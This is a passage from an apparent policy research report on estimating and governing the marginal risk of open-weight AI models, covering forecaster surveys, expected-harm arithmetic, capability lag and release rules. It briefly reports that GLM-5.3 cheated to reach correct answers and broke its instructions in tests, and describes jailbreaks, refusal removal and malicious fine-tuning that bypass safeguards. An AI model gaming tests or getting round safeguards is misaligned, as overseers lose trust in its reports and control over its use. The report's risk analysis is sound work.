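The survey also asked how measures that included closed weights would change the risk. The median expert expected a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if two measures were also in place. One required leading models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaking, and the other required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Because the first measure combined closed weights with jailbreak safeguards, the forecasts don't show how much of the reduction would come from closed weights alone.

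A median doesn't show how far apart the individual answers are. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the spread among 77 people the institute surveyed for a later study. This time they estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

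When forecasts disagree this much, the averaging method matters. Three forecasts of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% have an ordinary mean of about 0.44%, but their geometric mean, which is based on the average of their logarithms, is about 0.11%.

Parry and colleagues also studied how evidence changes such forecasts. Participants gave estimates before and after learning the results of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models did not significantly help novices. They then said what they would believe if a repeat of the trial in 2026 came out differently.

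| What forecasters knew or assumed | Median risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| Before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| After the results | 0.2% |
| A new trial in which 25% succeed with models and 5% without | 0.7% |
| A new trial in which 50% succeed | 1.3% |

Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would only about double the median forecast. This makes sense if most of the uncertainty is about who would attempt an attack and how far the disease would spread, which a laboratory trial doesn't measure. The forecasts were much closer together the second time, but the participants had also seen one another's answers, so imitation may explain some of the agreement.

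Forecasts are much closer together when they can start from annual figures. In 2025, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what the figure would be in 2031 and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. These forecasts are within a factor of about two. However, they cover all reported cybercrime, and the $24 billion gap between the two cases is the effect of faster AI progress in general, not of open weights.

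### Rare and very large events

A few years of data can't settle an argument about events as rare as these. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

For T = 3, this chance falls to 5% when λ is about 1. Three years without a catastrophe therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Excluding a rate of 1.5% a year at the same confidence would take about 200 years without a catastrophe. Three such years are only 1.04 times as likely at a true rate of 0.3% a year as at 1.5%, so they give almost no reason to prefer the lower figure.

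This calculation also assumes a constant rate. If models are becoming more useful to attackers, the early years are even less informative about the later ones.

Averages over short periods are misleading for the same reason. An event that does $1 trillion of damage once a century costs an average of $10 billion a year, but about nine decades in ten would pass without a loss. *Estimated future mortality*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, uses simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year worldwide. That average comes from infrequent, severe pandemics, so an estimate based only on a quiet decade would be far lower.

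Cybercrime is common, but its worst cases are rare. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a serious lack of data on how often rare, costly incidents happen and how much damage they do. An attack can also spread from one system to others that depend on it, so the first victim's loss may be a small part of the total.

The calculation may omit some catastrophes because no analyst has thought of them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose systematically generating and refining descriptions of possible catastrophes before attaching numbers to them. The formula counts an unimagined kind of attack as zero attempts, which makes the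 total too low by an unknown amount.

### Unknown attackers

The number of attempts is hard to estimate even for familiar crimes, since attackers don't publish their plans and many failures go unnoticed. It can also change quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. An estimate for 2021 based on the 2020 count would have been more than twenty times too low. The rise, which AI did not cause, shows how fast a technique can spread among people who already have a motive.

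Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into combat and daily operations. But a group that uses AI for its ordinary work may never attempt the rare, large attacks that most catastrophe forecasts cover. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with extremists exploiting AI as it becomes part of everyday software. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. An estimate that counts only the largest attacks would miss the cumulative harm from smaller, conventional ones.

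Developers rarely say exactly which attackers they have in mind. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, their assumptions are often implicit, inconsistent or without an empirical basis. The taxonomy, which dates from June 2026, proposes that evaluators describe the attacker by six attributes before they run any tests:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
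- organizational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each attribute has several tiers, so two evaluators can check whether they mean the same kind of attacker. This resembles preregistering a trial.

The studies of fine-tuning and uplift differ on nearly all of these attributes. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with at least $1 million when it tested gpt-oss. Hong and colleagues studied laboratory novices for eight weeks, and Yu and colleagues gave experienced hackers eight hours. An analyst who multiplies the hackers' uplift by the number of novices gets an estimate that applies to neither group.

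Even correct averages can go badly wrong if they mix different attackers. Consider two invented groups:

| Group | Attempts per year | Rise in the chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01 percentage points | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Skilled teams | 5 | 5 percentage points | $1 billion | $250 million |

The total is about $250 million. Multiplying the 1,005 attempts by the average rise and the average damage gives about $2 million, which is more than a hundred times too low. The five skilled teams cause nearly all the harm because they combine the largest rise with the largest damage, and averaging each column separately ignores that link. The analyst should therefore calculate the product for each type of attacker and then add the results.

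### Later methods, secret evidence and defence

An estimate made at release goes out of date as training methods improve, as they did for Z.ai's GLM models. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points in its first year, and better methods double that increase each year. Over three years the increases add up to 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 if the first year's figure had lasted. The analyst has to forecast these improvements and also whether newer models will improve what attackers could do without this one, which would shrink its marginal contribution.

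Some of the evidence that would narrow the range exists but isn't public. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that companies often disclose very little about their methods and results. They may be withholding details that could help an attacker, though Epoch AI doubts that this is the only reason. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a low estimate rests on strong results or weak tests.

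According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, similar worries about information hazards led the organizers of a 2022 forecasting tournament to leave one question on pathogens out of the main event and ask about pathogens in a separate survey instead. In cybersecurity, companies often conceal breaches to protect their reputations, and SaferAI's researchers found widely different published values for the same statistic.

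Defenders use open-weight models too, and the short formula has no term for the harm they prevent. Suppose attackers' use of a model adds $100 million in losses a year, while defenders' use prevents between $50 million and $150 million. The net effect is then somewhere between a $50 million increase and a $50 million decrease in annual losses. The short formula multiplies three positive numbers, so its result can never be negative, and an analyst who uses only that formula rules out a net benefit before looking at any evidence.

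The size of the defensive benefit is unclear. Early expert polling cited in the threat-actor taxonomy suggests that AI may favor attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them and may not trust an unreliable AI tool inside an important system. SaferAI predicts more successful attacks as AI improves, assuming defenses stay as they are.

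### Testing the forecasters

Because data on catastrophes are so scarce, it would help to know whose judgment to trust. Forecasters can build a track record on related questions that are answered sooner, but the evidence so far is mixed. In the 2025 survey, most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected models to help laboratory novices much more than they did. People who underestimate what models can do and overestimate what novices can do with them might either underestimate or overestimate the risk of an outbreak.

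The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The experts surveyed in 2025 estimated that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it then did. Yet the median in the later survey was 0.3%, even though that survey defined the outcome more broadly. The panels were different, so the gap doesn't prove that any expert was inconsistent, but it is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the current risk.

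Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the trial better than virologists did. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5%. But even the 15 people who predicted the trial best disagreed widely about the chance of an outbreak. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

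Another possible test comes from the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and co-authors published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what could have led to it. This one examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may occur.

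Because the predictions are about how an attack would happen, they can test whether someone understands the route to harm, but not whether their estimate of the number of attempts is right. Nobody can check the predictions fully until such an attack happens.

Other forecasters could make the test more informative by attaching a probability to each prediction now. Suppose one person gives each of the nine predictions an 80% chance, another gives each 50%, and seven come true. If the predictions were independent, this result would be about 4.3 times as likely under the first person's probabilities as under the second's. But all nine concern a single event, so several would probably come true or fail together, which would make the evidence weaker than this ratio suggests.

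### Do rough numbers help or mislead?

One objection to publishing such estimates is that they can seem more precise than they are. A reader may remember "$2.2 million" and forget that the range covered four orders of magnitude. Kempkey and colleagues used their formula only to judge which way each factor would move, not how far. For loss of control over AI systems, they declined to fill in a formula because the mechanisms were too speculative.

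SaferAI's results show how a single total can mislead. In two of its scenarios, AI appeared to benefit the victims of attacks, perhaps partly because the estimated ranges were too narrow, and someone who saw only the total would not have known this. The estimates also came from small groups. Choosing the mean or the median can change the answer fiftyfold, so a developer or a campaigner could report whichever suited them without stating anything false.

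But people who decline to give numbers still make estimates. A developer that values the benefits of a release at $50 million a year and publishes the weights on that basis has in effect judged the expected added harm to be smaller. In the invented example, the median of $2.2 million would support that judgment, but the mean of $110 million would contradict it. Nobody would notice this conflict if the developer had written only that the marginal risk was small.

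Describing risk in words can also hide disagreement. Two forecasters who put the probability of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% and 1% might both call it "very unlikely" and think they agree, although their estimates differ by a factor of 200. SaferAI's main argument for publishing its figures is that they let experts see exactly where they disagree.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers also have to set aside money based on their estimates, which gives them a reason to be careful that survey participants don't have.

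The case for stating the numbers is stronger than the case against, provided that analysts publish the inputs for each type of attacker along with the total. The objections mostly apply to a single figure given without its range or assumptions. If the inputs are published, a critic who thinks there are ten times as many capable attackers can change that number and recalculate the total. The total is still too uncertain for a regulator to enforce a limit on it, because two competent analysts could easily place the same model on opposite sides of the limit.

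## Should policy act before the size of the risk is known?

Governments and developers have to decide about releases while estimates of the harm still span several orders of magnitude. How long they can wait for better evidence depends on how soon open-weight models will have the abilities that worry them. The best available guide to that timing is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

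### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models hacked about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In the institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

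The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for the most capable open model at hacking. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. These ranged from tasks suited to a technical person who knows little about security to tasks suited to a specialist with at least ten years' experience. It also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then compared the two models' release dates with those of the closed models that had the most similar results.

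| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The range of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two. The newsletter Import AI (2026) places DeepSeek's model between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5 on the short tasks, which would mean it lags by 5 to about 8 months.

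AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. When a model gets stuck in one, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill or struggles with long tasks. The networks also have no active defenders. The estimate covers only hacking, so it doesn't measure the lag in biology.

The institute made no special effort to elicit the open models' full capabilities, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with good data and enough computing power might also shorten the lag by fine-tuning an existing model instead of waiting for a new release. Z.ai took about two months to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking, through post-training alone.

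Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, though each attempt would probably get less far.

Later measurements give similar figures. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index and found that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, AISI reported that the gap had broadly held, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June. The lag had changed little since July, but the models that anyone could download had become much more capable.

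### What the lag can warn of

If a closed model shows a new ability in April and open models lag by 4 to 7 months, an open model will probably have the same ability between August and November. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, and the same researchers judged it strong at this too. Donweb's article on their work, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

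Other measures put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. Barry's figure would place it level with those of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0. The lag evidently depends on which skill an evaluator measures. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits if customers and regulators see GLM-5.3 as dangerous.

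This kind of forecast assumes that open models will keep advancing at a similar pace. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. The forecast also depends on closed developers announcing what their models can do. If they keep their strongest models private for longer, defenders will get less warning, even if the true lag stays the same.

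The lag also doesn't indicate how much harm will follow. According to Donweb, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, but the lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence because victims often conceal attacks and investigators can rarely identify the model used.

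### Four views on when to act

One view is that governments should restrict open weights only when they have evidence of marginal risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this position in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to collect evidence and prepare to act.

The case for waiting is that a restriction's drawbacks are certain but its benefits are not. Researchers lose access and small companies lose a cheap product, whether or not the feared harm would have occurred. Fears about earlier models proved excessive. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it worried about misuse, then released it after seeing no strong evidence of any. Farahany summarizes an argument that premature restrictions could backfire and that some calls for them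 may protect profitable businesses rather than the public. People also favor different policies depending on which risk worries them. Someone concerned about bias would want open weights so that outsiders can audit them, while someone concerned about catastrophe would want them closed.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. A government can act in time if it accepts the results of pre-release tests and uplift trials, but waiting until people have been harmed would be too late, because the weights will already be on thousands of computers.

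Some people want policy to act early because the size of the risk is unknown. Chan and colleagues ended their 2023 paper on fine-tuning by stressing the urgent need for mitigations, even though they thought the hazards were very uncertain. Withholding a model keeps both options open, because a developer can publish it later but can't withdraw it once it is published. This argument is strongest for rare catastrophes, since a few years without one are weak evidence of how likely they are.

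Tse and colleagues reach a more limited version of the same conclusion. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can control how they use it. Early action will also stop many harmless releases, and a government that blocks them may never find out that they were harmless.

Another approach is to use the lag to strengthen defences. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the most capable closed models. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Unlike a ban, repairing a vulnerability protects people whichever model an attacker uses and wherever that model's developer is based. Repairs are also worthwhile even if the marginal risk turns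 out to be small.

Open models can help with defensive work. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's models, because guardrails had stopped leading American models from helping. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

But defenders need time to distribute a repair as well as to write it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 took Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A published repair can help an attacker until users install it. Defences also differ between fields. A company can update its software within months, but a country can't build up vaccine production that quickly, and no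 repair protects a person whose photographs are already online.

Finally, developers and governments can agree on triggers in advance. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Full weights, with ordinary safety practices |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Staged or restricted, for example to approved researchers or through a hosted service |
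| Red | Unacceptable | None until a new evaluation |

An advance agreement settles what evidence will count before a company has a finished model and a launch date to protect. It can also focus effort where it matters, by requiring the most intensive evaluation for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones and a light evaluation for a model far behind them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want policy to consider more than whether a model is open or closed.

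The weakness of the zones is that they depend on an overall judgment of the model, its likely users and society's defences. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and both will have a commercial interest in choosing green. If a green model later turns out to belong in red, nobody can recall it, and society can only defend against the harm it enables.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A government that waits for evidence needs to decide beforehand what evidence would make it act, and that decision is a trigger. Because open models lag behind closed ones, a closed model first showing a dangerous ability may be a better trigger than an open model doing so. Regulators would then have several months to arrange tests, and defenders would know what to prepare for.

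### When is it worth waiting?

An invented example makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that releasing a model would bring a benefit of 100, in any unit, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would also cause harm of 500. On average, releasing it now is worth

100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50

A delay would cost 10, so a later release would bring a benefit of only 90. If the delay reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer can publish it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth

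0.9 × 90 = 81

If the delay reveals nothing, the developer takes the same gamble later for a smaller benefit:

90 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Whether waiting is much better or slightly worse than releasing now therefore depends entirely on what the developer learns. Real reviews fall between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a review detects a dangerous model, and suppose it never flags a safe one as dangerous. The value of waiting is then 40 + 41q, which is more than 50 if q is above about 24%. If the review also flagged one safe model in ten as dangerous, q would have to be above about 44% for waiting to be better.

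Delay has value because the developer can't withdraw weights once they are published. Suppose it could withdraw a dangerous model after the model had done harm of 50 and no good, as is roughly possible with a hosted model. Releasing now would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and the developer should release first and learn from what happens.

Competing models can make releasing immediately better than waiting. If they would cause 80% of the harm anyway, this release adds harm of only 100 in the dangerous case. Releasing now is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 90, while waiting to learn whether the model is dangerous is still worth 81.

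But rivals may supply much of the benefit too. If they would provide 80% of it as well, the benefit, the harm and the loss from delay all shrink to a fifth. Releasing now is then worth 10 and waiting until the size of the risk is known is worth 16.2, so waiting is again the better choice. A developer who argues that the harm would happen without its model also has to consider whether the benefit would. A government that could bind all the rivals would also have less reason to subtract the harm they cause.

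The example assumes a harm of 500, but nobody could give an exact figure for a real model. The table shows what happens without rivals if the harm is ten times smaller or larger.

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Release now | Delay that reveals the truth | Delay that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| 500 | 50 | 81 | 40 |
| 5,000 | −400 | 81 | 0 |

In the first row, the developer should publish even a model it knows to be dangerous, because the benefit exceeds the harm. A review can't change that decision, so it only wastes time. In the last row, the developer should publish nothing without good evidence of safety, which is why the final figure is zero. Information is therefore valuable when the range of possible harm includes some values that favor release and others that don't, but a wide range is not in itself a reason to wait or to act.

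To decide whether to delay a release for review, a regulator needs to know what the review could detect, whether a bad result would stop the release, how much users would lose from the delay, and how much of the harm and benefit would come from rivals' models anyway. Researchers can estimate most of these more easily than the expected harm in deaths or dollars. The regulator also has to consider who weighs the harm against the benefit. A developer gets much of the benefit of a release while other people bear most of the harm, so a developer acting in its own interest will tend to publish too soon.

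### What could two weeks of testing reveal?

GLM-5.3 from Z.ai is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying the release of a model's weights for safety. The company launched the model on August 14, 2026 without its weights. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), while selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to *GLM-5.3* on the German site KIberblick.

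Tse and colleagues, some of whom are Z.ai staff, present this as an example of staged release. For two weeks, programmers got much of the model's benefit from a version that Z.ai could still change or withdraw, so they lost little from the delay. If the loss from delay in the invented example were 1 instead of 10, a review would be worthwhile even if it detected only 3% of dangerous models.

That holds only if a bad result would have stopped the release. Z.ai said at the launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, after more safety evaluation, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported. The company could have postponed the date, but announcing it in advance made that harder. It also published no findings from the safety review, including in the model card, which lists scores on 16 benchmarks. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't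 judge what the delay achieved.

In two weeks, evaluators can run standard hacking tests, try to get past a model's safeguards, remove its refusals and test it again. Government institutes can work at that speed too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American institutes produced the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

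Security partners could also use the time to search their own software for flaws before attackers had the same tool. By the launch, Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 projects, and the company rated over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity. Two weeks would have been very little time for maintainers to fix them and get the fixes to users.

Some questions take longer to answer. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, and a well-funded attempt to add dangerous ability by fine-tuning could easily take months. Reviewers cannot observe, before release, what criminals will do with the weights.

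The most informative results on GLM-5.3 came after the weights were public. On September 17, the US testing center CAISI named it the open-weight model most capable at hacking. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. On October 30, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions.

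Z.ai could have found the weak safeguards within its two weeks, and may have done so. It may have seen little point in strengthening them, since people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Lee's Firefox experiment is a better example of what a short review might miss. It measured a specific way of using the model that ordinary benchmarks don't cover and that someone had to think of first. More time would help reviewers find such uses, but so would more testers, because a few chosen partners will have fewer ideas than the public would after a release. Giving many outside teams temporary access would provide some of that variety before the decision became final.

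The size of the model limited who could use the weights at first. KIberblick puts the full version at 1,508 gigabytes and the smallest compressed copy at 217, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. It argues that the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested, because anyone with suitable hardware could already have paid for a hosted model. But a private copy frees an attacker from the provider's oversight. Another company offered compressed copies on the day of the release, so a recall would have been too late almost immediately.

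OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. They can keep this requirement in place for as long as the danger lasts, whereas Z.ai permanently lost its controls over GLM-5.3 when it published the weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the GLM-5.3 launch by warning that such open models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

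### The rules now in force

The European Union has the most explicit rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. These developers must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues note that releasing a model under an open license doesn't exempt its developer from these duties.

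Someone who modifies a model can also become legally responsible for it if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If it did, the modifier counts as a provider, with duties that cover only the modification.

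Almost no malicious fine-tuning would come near that threshold. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the original number of training tokens, and a third would be about 600 times as many. Removing refusals takes far less training. A computing threshold can identify a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a change that takes little computing can do more harm than one that takes a lot. An anonymous person who uploads an uncensored copy is also unlikely to report it to a regulator. In practice, the EU's rules act mainly on the original developer, before release, and on the firms that build products from the model.

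A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote in October that the government had still not published its testing framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Thirty days would be about twice as long as Z.ai's review, but a Chinese developer has little reason to join a voluntary American arrangement.

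An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should, like anyone else, have to reduce foreseeable risks. This approach avoids the main drawback of a ban, but regulators would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, using estimates as uncertain as the present ones.

Export controls are more forceful, but they work best on things a company still holds. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have an open-weight model switched off this way, because other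 people hold copies of the weights.

A government can still control advanced chips, access to hosted models, and weights that a company in its territory has not yet published. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint for the largest models, but smaller models, including many of the uncensored ones on Hugging Face, need far fewer chips.

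Just Security points out that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home. They would also require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. In the invented example, rivals' models would still enable the harm and would also provide the benefits.

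A developer's license adds little protection. GLM-5.3's license lets anyone fine-tune the model. Only companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to sell access to it must undergo a security review by Z.ai. KIberblick interprets this requirement as aimed at the largest cloud providers. Regulators can already find those companies more easily than other users, and a criminal would ignore the license.

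The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, so the Chinese government has the most direct control over new releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping endorsed open source and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these aims. If China began to restrict releases, the capability lag would probably lengthen, and developers elsewhere would find it harder to argue that a rival would cause the harm anyway.

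## Which research would narrow the uncertainty most?

A study of open-weight models is most useful if its result could change what a developer or government does, and that study may not be the one that addresses the largest unknown. In the invented example of expected harm, knowing both the number of attempts and the damage per success would narrow the range from about four orders of magnitude to 1.7, far more than a perfect uplift trial would. But researchers can observe attempts and damage only after a release, if at all, whereas they can test a model beforehand.

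This table ranks five kinds of study by their value for release and policy decisions. The costs are rough estimates.

| Rank | Study | Unknown it would reduce | Cost | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared tampering tests | How much ability a release adds for people who can fine-tune | Weeks, and perhaps over $1 million for a large model | Whether to publish the weights |
| 2 | Uplift trials | Whether fine-tuning makes people more successful | Modest for hacking, millions of dollars for laboratory work | Which test scores should block a release |
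| 3 | Repeated tests of old weights | How much more dangerous a model becomes after release | Mostly computing | How much safety margin the next release needs |
| 4 | Tracing of modified models | How many there are, and where they come from | Low for public models | Where hosting sites should act |
| 5 | Better incident reports | How often modified models contribute to harm | Low per report, but years of work | Whether policy should target fine-tuning at all |

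Someone who mainly wanted to estimate total harm would put incident reports first.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Nine concern training data, tamper-resistant training and staged release. The other seven concern measurement. Four of these are about tampering tests, and three are about provenance, which means establishing what a model is and how people have changed it.

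### Tampering tests with equal effort

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for its worst-case test but did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. In a shared test, an outside team would spend the same budget fine-tuning a new model and each of its rivals. If the new model's lead disappeared, marginal risk would be a weak reason to withhold it. If the lead grew, the developer would have a reason to delay release.

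Hossain and colleagues have built much of what such a test needs. Their open toolkit, TamperBench, searched 40 settings for each attack on each model, so no model got an easier test. One of the nine attacks was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models, but an evaluator who used only that attack would have underestimated the danger from the other seven models.

Thorough searches are expensive for large models. Testing a new model and three rivals with nine attacks and 40 settings per attack takes 4 × 9 × 40 = 1,440 runs, or about $1.4 million at an assumed $1,000 per run. One problem on Casper and colleagues' list is finding out which attacks are redundant. If three attacks were enough, the cost would fall by two-thirds.

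Another problem is deciding which modifications a worst-case test should include. Most research covers fine-tuning, but people can also weaken safeguards by merging or compressing models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes rigorous worst-case estimates as an unsolved problem, and says countries share an interest in managing open-weight risks. TamperBench's published results mainly cover refusals in small models, but a release decision also requires attacks that add dangerous skills to be compared on equal terms.

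"Equal effort" needs a definition. The same number of training tokens costs more on a larger model, so a comparison by tokens favors attacks on large models. Comparing models at equal spending is closer to the choice an attacker faces. The team should also set the budget in advance, because a developer that wants to publish its model benefits from tuning that model badly and its rivals' models well.

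### How many people an uplift trial needs

A trial could randomly assign people to a fine-tuned open model, the originally released version of that model, a closed model or web search alone. Comparing the two versions of the open model would isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the closed one would show whether it offers anything people couldn't already get. Adding a fifth group with an older open model would be the most direct way to measure the effect of the new release, but it would make the trial more expensive.

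The difficulty is that such trials need many participants when few succeed. If p₀ and p₁ are the success rates in two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The factor 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Example | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| What Hong and colleagues assumed when planning their laboratory trial | 18.8% and 40.4% | 73 |
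| Web search and a fine-tuned model (invented) | 5% and 10% | 470 |
| The released and fine-tuned versions (invented) | 8% and 10% | 3,500 |
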